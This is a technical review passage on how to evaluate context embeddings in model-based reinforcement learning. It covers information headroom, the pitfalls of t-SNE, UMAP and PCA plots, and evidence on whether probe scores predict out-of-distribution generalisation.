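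Smirnov and colleagues calculated the information for three simulated environments in stages. They began with a fixed set of states and equally likely contexts, then switched to the states a randomly acting agent visits, and finally weighted the contexts by how plausible they were in each state.

| Hidden context | Fixed states, equal weights | Visited states, equal weights | Visited states, plausible weights |
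|---|---|---|---|
| Wind in a grid world | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Probability that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Corner that attracts a moving point | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the wind world, the agent's choice of states explains a small part of the fall in headroom. The larger part comes from the last step, mostly because the agent's position already reveals the wind. Some of that part could also arise because episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, so winds that delay the agent contribute more data. This can't happen in the attractor world, where all episodes have the same length, yet headroom still fell by 89%. Action failures have little headroom at any stage because they change the next state only slightly.

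Resets in the attractor world show that the evidence about the hidden corner is mainly in the point's velocity. Moving the point to a random position every ten steps raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143 nats, but setting its velocity to zero as well raised it to 0.473. An embedding that only copied the current position and velocity could therefore score well on the hidden corner without inferring anything from the history.

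A probe on the current state alone would detect this. The experimenter can then fit another probe to the state and embedding together, and attribute only the improvement to the embedding. If R² rises from 0.81 to 0.95 in the example with two winds, the embedding has removed 0.14 of the 0.19 that the state left unexplained, or about 74%. Pimentel and colleagues define a similar quantity, the information in a representation beyond that in a control variable, which for a context is I(c; z | s).

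A restricted shuffle can serve the same purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a language model's hidden state will succeed when transplanted. Success is more common at early positions in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models tested. For a hidden parameter, the experimenter could shuffle contexts only among histories that end in similar states.

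Low headroom also changes how to interpret a poor score. In the wind world, an ideal next-state predictor is almost as accurate without information about the wind, so an encoder can omit it with little increase in prediction error. If a probe then fails to recover the wind from the embedding, that failure does not indicate a fault in training.

This reasoning applies to one-step prediction on the data the agent collected. Drag may hardly affect the next frame but change a forecast 16 steps ahead, so a model trained on longer forecasts gains more from storing it. The headroom also depends on the loss function. A context that changes only how noisy the motion is has headroom under log loss, but representing it does not reduce an encoder's squared error. The headroom can also rise when the agent starts from new states, as it did when Smirnov and colleagues kept moving the agent in the wind world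 to random positions.

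## What plots of embeddings can and cannot show

A probe score summarises an embedding in one number, whereas a plot with points coloured by the true parameter lets the experimenter check whether the colours separate, follow an order or trace a curve. In several early papers, such a plot was the only direct evidence of what the embedding contained.

### Three early plots

*VPE* (Arnekvist, Kragic and Stork, 2018) gave each of 40 simulated pendulums its own eight latent numbers and learned them together with a network that estimates future reward. The pendulums differed in mass and in the penalty for applying torque. The training objective pulled unneeded coordinates towards a standard normal distribution, and only two coordinates clearly differed from it. Plots of these two against the true values showed mass varying along one direction of the plane and the torque penalty along a perpendicular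 direction. Both parameters came from continuous ranges, so the plots could show order as well as grouping.

In a second task, a robot pushed a box whose axis of rotation varied. Of the embedding's eight coordinates, one tracked the position of the axis, two carried no information, and five carried information that Arnekvist and colleagues could not link to the axis. They note that the embedding may also encode differences between the policies that generated the training data. Colouring a plot by the axis position would not reveal such differences.

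In 2019, Zhou and colleagues made scatter plots of embeddings for two tasks and saw similar environments lying close together. In Striker, where a robot arm hits an object towards a target, the embedding had two numbers, which they plotted directly. The hopping robot's embedding had eight, which they reduced to two with t-SNE. An extra training loss had pushed the average embeddings of different environments at least a fixed distance apart and kept each environment's own embeddings close together, so the separate clusters are partly a product of that loss. The loss did not reward placing similar environments side by side, so any such order is better evidence that the encoder had learned about the dynamics. In the hopping robot's plot, the amount of red showed the average mass of four body parts, so a robot with a heavy torso and a light foot could have the same colour as one with a light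 torso and a heavy foot.

*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) plots its ten-dimensional embeddings with both PCA and t-SNE and, as a useful control, plots raw state-action data the same way. For a pole on a cart, it describes the embeddings as "clearly separated" and the raw data as "scattered and disjointed". It is unclear which parameter the colours show, because the text mentions both push force and mass, while the list of settings includes force and pole length but not mass.

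The control is also weaker than it looks because it used raw states, whereas the encoder received changes in state. The push force largely determines how much the cart's velocity changes in one step, so a plot of the encoder's inputs might have separated the forces without any training.

### What PCA preserves

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variance by computing the eigenvectors of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The plot shows each embedding's position along the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Because this is an orthogonal projection, it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the embedding space, but points that overlap may differ greatly in a direction the plot omits.

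A plot of the first two principal components may omit the direction that encodes a parameter. Suppose an embedding has three independent coordinates that encode a pendulum's average speed, starting angle and length, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 respectively. The first two components explain 95% of the variance but contain no information about length, although a linear probe on the full embedding would recover it perfectly. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from human genetics. In a PCA of 3,450 genotypes, the first two components explained only 5.8% of the variance, and one group that overlapped with others in the plot was separate along the third component.

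### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together and makes no attempt to preserve long distances. For embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, it computes the probability that i would choose j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every point except i. The algorithm chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets and which is called the perplexity. Adding p(j | i) and p(i | j) and dividing by 2n, where n is the number of points, gives Pᵢⱼ. In the plot, the similarity Qᵢⱼ of two dots is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), where yᵢ and yⱼ are their positions. The algorithm then moves the dots to reduce

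KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Because σᵢ adapts to the local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large. The distance between clusters in the plot also means little. The exponential is about e⁻⁵⁰ for two clusters 10σ apart and e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ for two clusters 100σ apart. Both are practically zero, so the layout contains almost no information about which pair is closer.

Even the gap around a cluster can mislead. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's output unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction above. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce the same plots as before. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025)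 use this fact to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by at most 1%.

These results are less worrying for a short context embedding than for a large hidden layer. The proofs use one fewer dimension than there are points, and a ten-dimensional space can hold at most 11 points at equal distances from one another. Several hundred ten-number embeddings therefore cannot come close to all being the same distance apart, although world-model states with 768 numbers can come much closer.

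They also prove that, in any number of dimensions, t-SNE cannot place an outlier much further from the other dots than about 3.3 times their overall width, however extreme the outlier is. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width, and some outliers landed among the other dots. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

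UMAP, a popular alternative, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the plot by pulling neighbours together and pushing all points apart. Its pull is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes clusters look more compact. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP also produced very different plots of nearly identical datasets, though adding a single point disrupted its clusters less than t-SNE's. Repeated runs on the same data with the same default settings can also produce different layouts and artefacts, as UMAP plots in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) show.

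Researchers often ignore these limits. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots and 8 experts on the methods. They found that people still frequently interpret distances between clusters, despite years of published warnings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found this mistake common.

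### Clusters, order and interpolation

A separate cluster for each context suggests that the encoder distinguishes those contexts. It doesn't show how the encoder represents values between them, because the clusters may be in a scrambled order, as in the lookup-table example. Separate clusters can also appear when the encoder doesn't distinguish contexts. If the plot includes 50 overlapping histories from each episode and the perplexity is 30, most of a history's neighbours will come from its own episode, so t-SNE may draw each episode as a separate clump of one colour. With one episode per context, even the embedding that stores only the starting angle would then appear to separate the contexts perfectly.

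Clusters that follow the order of the parameter are better evidence, but with few training values they can do so by chance. Suppose an encoder scatters five clusters at random over a plane. Viewed from every direction in the plane, the clusters appear in 20 of the 120 possible orders, so the chance that they appear in increasing order from some direction is one in six. For n values the chance is 1/(n − 2)!, which is 1 for three values, 1/2 for four and 1/24 for six. Anyone who accepts order along a curve instead of a straight line will find it more often. Zhou and colleagues trained with five values of each parameter, as did Ndir and colleagues in two of their tasks.

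The most direct evidence of interpolation is that unseen values fall between their neighbours. In an example that Zhou and colleagues give, the training masses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the test masses are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. A plot with the test masses marked would show whether 2.5 falls between the clusters for 2 and 3, inside one of them, or somewhere unrelated. The experimenter can also check this in the full embedding. If μ₂ and μ₃ are the centres of the two clusters and z is the embedding of an episode with mass 2.5, then

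t = (z − μ₂) · (μ₃ − μ₂) / ‖μ₃ − μ₂‖²

is the fraction of the way from one centre to the other. It should lie between 0 and 1, and z should be close to the line joining the centres unless the embedding curves sharply there.

t-SNE and UMAP are poorly suited to showing either order or interpolation. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from brain tissue grown in the laboratory for up to 120 days, whose main variation was continuous development over time. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke the cells into clusters and did not show the continuous development. In the genetic data, a child with parents from different continents could appear inside one ancestry cluster instead of between two. An unseen mass could be misplaced in the same way even if the encoder had represented it correctly.

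Wang, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Context-Aware Dynamics Generalization for High-Dimensional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drew a stronger conclusion from a plot of this kind than it supports. They trained world models on several simulated robots and tested them on masses outside the training range. For a running cheetah, the training masses were 0.75 to 1.25 times the normal value, and the test masses were 0.2 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.8 times. In a t-SNE plot, the test embeddings lay near the training embeddings, and they concluded that the context representation generalises. But an encoder that failed to distinguish the test masses from the training masses could produce the same plot.

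Part of this closeness also comes from the design of the representation, which includes a weighted average of vectors learned in training. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the average always stays in the convex hull of those vectors, whatever the mass. The agents' higher rewards on the test masses are better evidence of generalisation than the plot.

### What a plot can reveal that a score hides

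Plots are most useful for finding out why a score is low. Suppose rod lengths l are spread evenly around 1 m and an encoder outputs z = (l − 1)². Rods of 0.5 m and 1.5 m have the same embedding, so the best any probe can do is predict 1 m for every rod, and R² is zero. It would also be zero if z were random noise. A plot of z against length shows a parabola in the first case and a shapeless cloud in the second. The parabola shows that the encoder has kept each rod's distance from 1 m but lost whether the rod is longer or shorter, which suggests looking for a cause in the data or the loss.

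A collapsed encoder, which gives nearly the same embedding for every input, is also easy to recognise in a plot whose axes have a fixed scale. t-SNE hides collapse because multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change its output, so differences of a millionth can look as large as differences of one.

If the experimenter plots the embeddings directly or with PCA, outliers can reveal a few broken episodes or mislabelled contexts. Colouring the points by something other than the context can reveal other problems. For example, an embedding that starts each episode at zero and is updated as transitions arrive may vary more with the time step than with the mass. Colouring the points by time step makes this obvious.

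Plots of individual seeds also show differences that an average hides. An average R² of 0.5 over ten seeds could come from ten mediocre encoders, or from five with an R² of 1 and five with an R² of 0. A list of the ten scores would be enough to tell these cases apart, but the plots would also show whether the bad encoders had collapsed, folded the range or scrambled the order.

### How to make an honest plot

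The experimenter should plot a two-dimensional embedding directly, with the same scale on both axes. For longer embeddings, PCA is a safer default than t-SNE or UMAP, and the plot should include the percentage of variance that the two components explain. The experimenter can fit the components on the training contexts alone and project the held-out contexts onto them. Standard t-SNE doesn't learn a map that can be applied to new points, so adding held-out contexts can rearrange the whole plot. If a paper uses t-SNE or UMAP, it should show plots from several settings and runs. De Bodt and colleagues also advise removing the axis ticks, because ticks suggest that distances are measurable.

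Plots should give held-out parameter values their own marker shape and colour the points by parameter value on a continuous scale, so that readers can tell whether the encoder interpolates or only separates contexts it saw in training. Plotting one dot per episode avoids clumps of near-identical histories, and drawing the dots in random order stops one context from covering another. The paper should show the plot for every seed, at least in an appendix, because a single chosen example could look ordered by chance. If five clusters look ordered by chance one time in six, ten useless encoders will produce one or two such plots on average.

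The raw-data control should apply the same dimensionality reduction to the encoder's exact input, including the same number of past steps and any differencing. An untrained encoder can serve as a second control, as it does for probe scores.

For a long embedding, the most informative picture may be a plot of the probe's held-out predictions against the true values, which requires no reduction to two dimensions. If the probe is fitted without any data from some parameter values, the plot shows whether its predictions for those values fall between its predictions for neighbouring values. De Bodt and colleagues recommend confirming any pattern seen in a two-dimensional plot with a separate analysis of the original data, and this plot is one such analysis for a hidden parameter.

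## Whether recovering the parameters predicts generalisation

A high probe score shows that an embedding contains information about a parameter in the contexts tested. Researchers often want to conclude that the agent will also cope with new contexts. That conclusion requires the parameter to matter for acting well, the policy or planner to use it correctly, and the encoder to keep working outside its training range.

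Each of these links can fail for the pendulum. Holding a uniform 1 kg rod still at 30 degrees from upright takes a torque of mgl · sin θ / 2, or about 2.5 newton-metres for each metre of length. An agent trained on rods of 0.5 to 1.5 m needed between 1.25 and 3.75 newton-metres, but a 2.5 m rod needs 6.25. If the encoder gives the long rod the same embedding as a 1.5 m one, the policy applies 3.75 newton-metres and the rod falls. If the encoder represents 2.5 m correctly, the policy may still apply 3.75, because it never had to push harder in training. In both cases, a probe can have an R² of 1 on rods within the training range. If the task were only to keep a hanging rod at rest, zero torque would be right for every length, so the agent would not need to know the length.

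Direct evidence is scarce. In two of Ndir and colleagues' four tasks, the agent with the lower probe error generalised worse. Liao and Cao found a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and a measure of use, rather than the probe score.

### 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest known test of this question. Träuble and colleagues trained 240 encoders on camera images of a simulated robot finger that moves a cube around a bowl-shaped arena. Each encoder learned to compress an image into ten numbers from which a second network could rebuild it. The images showed cubes of eight colours. The team then froze the encoders and trained policies to reach for the cube or push it to a goal, using only four of the colours. Each policy received the embedding and the finger's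 joint angles and velocities.

They trained 20 reaching policies on every encoder and 10 pushing policies on each of 96 encoders. They then repeated the training with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies. They tested the policies on colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not, on colours new to both, on a sphere instead of a cube, and on the real robot.

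For each encoder, they fitted small neural networks and boosted trees to predict the joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and colour from the embedding, and scored these probes on familiar images. They also fitted neural probes on some colours and scored them on others, using the same kinds of shift as in the policy tests. The table shows which scores tracked the policies' reward in the reaching task.

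| Probe score | Training reward | Reward, colours new to the policy only | Reward, colours new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural probe, familiar images | yes | yes | hardly |
| Boosted trees, familiar images | yes | no | no |
| Neural probe, scored under the same shift | not applicable | yes | yes, more strongly |

The results for pushing were similar but weaker. An ordinary probe score was therefore informative as long as the images were within the encoder's training data. When the images were also new to the encoder, only a probe tested under the same shift predicted which policies would do well.

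The difference between the two kinds of probe matters for studies that use tree-based methods, as Ndir and colleagues did. The neural probe had the same architecture as the policy, so it measured what a network of that kind could extract from the embedding. Boosted trees may extract information from the embedding in ways that the policy cannot.

Most of the correlation came from the cube's position and rotation. The policy received the joint angles directly, so it gained little from an embedding that also encoded them. Averaging the probe score over all seven quantities would therefore have mixed information the policy needed from the embedding with information it did not.

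Träuble and colleagues also tested whether it helps to store each quantity in a separate coordinate. Some measures of this separation correlated weakly with reward on colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder. The correlation disappeared once they compared encoders with similar neural probe scores, so it mattered to these policies whether the encoder captured the information, not how it arranged it. Even with the penalty on the policy's first layer, which encourages a policy to rely on few coordinates, separation had no clear benefit.

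Among 960 reaching policies from 96 encoders, those whose encoders had good probe scores on shifted images also tended to do better on the real robot, especially if the probe had been scored on real photographs. Träuble and colleagues tested 50 policies with high scores of this kind on green and blue cubes, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. They ran no low-scoring policies for comparison in that test, so the correlation across the 960 is the better evidence. Fitting a probe also took only about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy.

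However, Träuble and colleagues changed colour, shape and the move from simulation to reality, and did not deliberately vary the dynamics. A policy generalises to a new cube colour by ignoring it, because colour has no bearing on how the finger should move. To generalise to a new hidden mass, the policy has to detect the new value and act differently. The shifted probe score also measured whether a probe could still find the cube when its colour was unfamiliar, not whether the probe could identify the colour. A recovery test for a hidden mass measures whether a probe can identify the mass, which is the quantity that changes.

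### When a readable context does not help

*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, October 2026) illustrates how much a model's ability to recover the parameters can differ from its ability to generalise. Mesbah and Wu trained world models in one room of a grid world and tested them in three others without further learning. The rooms had the same rules of movement but differed in location and layout. Some models received the agent's global position and direction, some received its direction and its distances to the nearest obstacles, and some received all three.

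The measure of generalisation was the error in predicting the next state, on a logarithmic scale:

G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room)

A G of 1 means that the error grew tenfold. With global positions, G rose in unseen rooms, most of all where both coordinates lay outside the training range. Predictions were much more stable with distances, and the combined input fell in between. Global coordinates identify the room exactly, because each room occupies its own part of the map, yet the models given only those coordinates and the direction generalised worst.

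Mesbah and Wu also fitted probes for one of the two methods, TD-MPC, which predicts in a learned embedding space. They fitted one probe on data from all four rooms to predict which room the agent was in. They fitted others in the training room to predict the agent's direction and its position within the room, then applied them unchanged elsewhere. These probes did not always transfer, and they failed most clearly when the whole room had moved and the model received absolute positions.

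A perfect embedding can fail such a test. Suppose an embedding copies the global horizontal position, and the experimenter moves the room two room widths to the right. A linear probe fitted in the original room will now be wrong by two room widths everywhere. The variance of a position spread evenly across the room is 1/12 of a squared room width, so R² falls to 1 − 4/(1/12) = −47. A probe refitted in the new room would score 1, so the embedding still contains the information, but a predictor or policy that learned in the old room would have the same problem as the old probe.

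The study bears on only part of the question, because it measured generalisation by prediction error, not reward. Each model was also trained in a single room, so it could not learn which differences between rooms to ignore. Still, these models did not need to encode room identity, so a high score on a probe for it would be no reason to expect good predictions in another room.

### Probing for what the policy needs

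If the problem is that probe targets may not be relevant to the task, one remedy is to choose targets that any good policy must be able to work out. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes for two such targets in nine Atari games: whether a reward occurs in the current state, and which action an expert would take. They noted that earlier studies had probed for the positions of objects without showing that the probe scores were related to performance.

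The paper compares nine ways of pretraining an encoder. Agents were trained on top of each frozen encoder, with ten seeds per game and 100,000 steps of play. The published averages for the nine methods give a rank correlation between the reward probe and game score of 0.92 or 0.93, depending on whether one uses the median or the interquartile mean. The paper reports weaker correlations for the expert's action, 0.57 and 0.39.

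The result for reward is strong, although it rests on only nine points. The agents used the frozen embedding, so this study, unlike most probing studies, compares the probe with a policy that had exactly the same information. The probe was less useful for distinguishing between methods with similar scores. Two methods scored 67.4 and 67.7 on the reward probe, yet their agents reached 0.50 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is human performance.

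However, the probes and the agents used the same games, so the study doesn't test what happens when the environment changes. The reward probe succeeds partly because it tests for the reward, which the agent is trying to obtain, rather than for a parameter of the environment. An experimenter who finds that an embedding encodes a parameter such as the mass of a load still has to show that the mass matters for the task.

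### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

World models that plan provide a clearer separation between reading a quantity and using it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a world model that turns each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how an action will change them. To plan, it tries out many sequences of actions in imagination and looks for one that minimises

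‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final embedding and z_goal is the embedding of an image of the goal. In TwoRoom, a dot has to reach a target, often through a door in a wall. A linear probe for the dot's position had a mean squared error of 0.008 for LeWorldModel and 0.008 for its closest rival, PLDM. A neural probe had an error of zero, to three decimals, for both. Yet LeWorldModel reached about 87% of its goals, while the methods it was compared with reached 97 to 100%.

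A third model, DINO-WM, also planned better than LeWorldModel, even though its linear probe error was about 60 times as high, at 0.488. In a block-pushing task, LeWorldModel planned better than DINO-WM, although linear probes read the block's position and angle more accurately from DINO-WM.

Maes and colleagues offer two explanations for TwoRoom that are hard to combine. The first is that their training method forces the embeddings to fill many dimensions, which may produce a poorly structured embedding in such a simple world. The second is that the embedding is no less informative, because the probe scores are equal, so the fault must lie in predicting future states or in planning.

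*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026), an independent reproduction, strongly supports the second explanation. Singh rebuilt the model from the paper and the released code. A linear probe read the dot's position with an R² of 0.9977, but the part of the model that predicts the next embedding stopped improving almost at once. Singh traced this to details of data handling that were not in any configuration file. Most importantly, five actions took place between consecutive images, but the reproduction had given the predictor only one. Correcting this and three other details reduced the prediction loss on held-out data from 0.306 to 0.009. The probe's R² hardly changed, from 0.9977 to 0.9971, so it gave no sign of the errors that had raised the prediction loss 36-fold.

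Planning success also depended heavily on the distance to the goal. Singh tested three versions of the model on the same 50 episodes, with limits of 50 steps for the near goals and 150 for the far ones. Position was almost perfectly readable from all three. The table gives one-step error relative to the error of assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Goals 25 steps ahead | Goals 100 steps ahead |
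|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.83 | 78% | 80% |
| Weights released with the paper | 0.41 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 26% |

Of the three models, those that predicted more accurately also planned better for near goals. For far goals, the least accurate predictor planned best by a wide margin, because the other two tended to overshoot. What caused this difference between the models is uncertain, since the least accurate one also used one past image where the others used three, and each result comes from a single training run. The original paper's appendix specifies the far goals in one version and the near goals in another, so readers of different versions would expect very different success rates from the same weights.

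Singh also tested a popular explanation for bad plans, that distance between embeddings ignores walls. With 110 pairs of goals matched for distance, the earlier version of the model reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of those in the other room, which seemed to confirm the explanation. This large gap disappeared in the corrected version, which reached 15% and 21%. However, the corrected version reached so few far goals of either kind that a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

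These results do not establish why LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM, because Singh did not retrain PLDM. With only 50 episodes, the 95% interval around the corrected version's 94% runs from 84% to 98%, which includes both the original 87% and the lower end of the competing methods' range. The published gap may be due more to training details and evaluation settings than to any lasting difference between the methods.

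One of Singh's mistakes gives direct evidence of how encoders can fail outside their training data. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified 32 by 32 pixel copy of TwoRoom that looked almost identical to the original to a person. Planning did worse there than random actions, but a position probe had an R² of 0.99 because Singh scored it on images from the original environment. The embeddings of the simplified images were about 25 times further from the training embeddings than the training embeddings were from one another. Scoring the probe on the simplified images would very probably have exposed the problem, as the shifted probes did for Träuble and colleagues.

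### The right variables and the wrong predictor

A model can also fail in new conditions even when it infers the hidden variable correctly and uses it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, studied transformers that receive several examples of an unknown function and must predict its value at a new point. In the simplest task, the function is y = w · x, and the hidden variable is the weights w, which are constant within a set of examples and differ between sets. The examples correspond to the few transitions that a context encoder sees, and w corresponds to the mass that the predictor needs.

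They compared a standard transformer, which can look back at the examples while predicting, with one that must first compress them into a short vector. The second design should favour recovery of w, and it did. A linear probe could read w from the vector far better than from the raw examples, although training never used the true values. The hidden variable was also readable in most of the more complex tasks.

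Mittal and colleagues also changed the vector so that it represented a different hidden variable, and the predictions changed accordingly. They could not do this in the standard transformer. The compressed version had therefore recovered the variable by both the readout and the use tests.

It generalised no better than the standard transformer. When the new points x came from a distribution three times as wide as in training, every model's error in the regression tasks rose sharply, and the standard transformer did slightly better. Adding a training loss to make the vector encode the true variable made almost no difference. But when Mittal and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the correct formula, which multiplied w by x, the model only had to infer w, and it solved most tasks even on the wider range. The exception was a task in which w was all the weights of a small neural network,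 which are too many to infer reliably from a few examples.

The encoder's task was easy in this experiment because the examples and the hidden variables came from the same distribution as before. Only the points at which the model had to predict were new, like a pendulum with a familiar rod at new angles and speeds. The result therefore tests the predictor separately from the encoder, and shows that a correct embedding is not enough to make the predictor extrapolate. In tasks that combined familiar parts of the hidden variable in new ways, all the models did fairly well, again with no clear advantage for the compressed version.

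### Doing better than with the true parameters

If the predictor or policy is what limits generalisation, giving it the exact parameters may not help either. Röder and colleagues compared agents that infer the context with agents that receive its true value, all built on the same world-model method. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity in training ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation tests used gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, and strings from 0.03 to 0.6. In the other, a two-legged walker had to handle changes in gravity and motor strength.

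The table gives the interquartile mean score on contexts outside the training range. It includes results for only the better of the two ways of feeding in the true context.

| Task and input | True context | Inferred context |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, measured state | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball in cup, images | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, measured state | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Walker, images | 0.777 | 0.758 |

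Agents with the inferred context did better in three of the four cases. When only one of the two parameters was outside its range, the results were mixed, and agents with the true context did better in the walker task and in the ball task with images. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents overfit to the true values they see in training. They also tried two versions of their encoder and highlighted the better one for each task, which slightly favours the inferred context. Even so, the gap in the first row is too large to treat the true parameters as an upper bound on an agent's performance, although they are an upper bound on the information available to it.

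A possible reason is that an imperfect encoder protects the policy from unfamiliar inputs. The policy has never received a gravity of 19.6. If the encoder maps it close to the embedding for 14.7, the policy gets a familiar input, and the behaviour that suits 14.7 may work tolerably well. In a probe, this would appear as a failure to extrapolate. Röder and colleagues found that the most influential coordinate of their embedding mixed the two parameters. Changing it made the imagined string shorter and gravity stronger at the same time, both of which make the ball swing faster. The agent extrapolated better with this mixture than with the two separate true values.

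Iannotta and colleagues' Pendulum results showed that the advantage is not universal. All agents also scored low in the ball task, where the agent without any context reached about 0.20. Röder and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their encoder can capture nearly all the information about the context from a short history. They note that the theorem does not cover the effect on the policy's performance, which depends on how the encoder, world model and policy learn together.

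### A test that would bear directly on the question

Träuble and colleagues had enough encoders and policies to answer the question, but they did not vary the dynamics, which a study of hidden parameters needs to do. The same design would work with pendulums of different lengths. An experimenter could train 100 encoders, with different objectives, sizes and seeds, on pendulums of 0.5 to 1.5 m, then freeze each encoder and train several policies on it using the same range of lengths. A probe fitted to each encoder's embeddings on those lengths would be tested on predicting the lengths of 2 to 3 m rods, and the policies would be tested on balancing the same rods. The experimenter would then calculate the correlation, across encoders, between the probe's score and the policies' average return (total reward per episode).

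The probe must be able to extrapolate, which rules out random forests. A linear probe could predict l, log l or 1/l, and the experimenter could choose between these by holding out all the data for some lengths within the training range. The experimenter should also check that knowing the length helps with the long rods, by training reference agents on them with and without the true length. If both do equally well, no embedding of length can help. Long rods may be harder to balance whatever the agent knows, so the experimenter should rank the encoders separately on each rod and then average the ranks.

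The precision of the estimated correlation depends on the number of encoders. With 20 encoders, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100, the interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. Noise in the returns also biases the correlation towards zero. If half the variance in measured return comes from the policies' seeds, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.49, so each encoder needs several policies.

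A positive correlation could still arise because some encoders are better at everything. The experimenter should therefore compare encoders that have similar training returns and similar probe scores within the training range, much as Träuble and colleagues did when they tested the value of separate coordinates. If the score on long rods still predicts return among these encoders, it provides information that the usual check does not.

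If it does not, a further experiment could show whether the encoder or the policy failed. The experimenter would freeze each encoder and train a new policy on the long rods. A large improvement, close to the return of the reference agent that knows the true length, would mean that the embedding contained the necessary information but the old policy could not use it. If the new policy did no better than a reference agent without the length, the encoder would have failed outside its training range.
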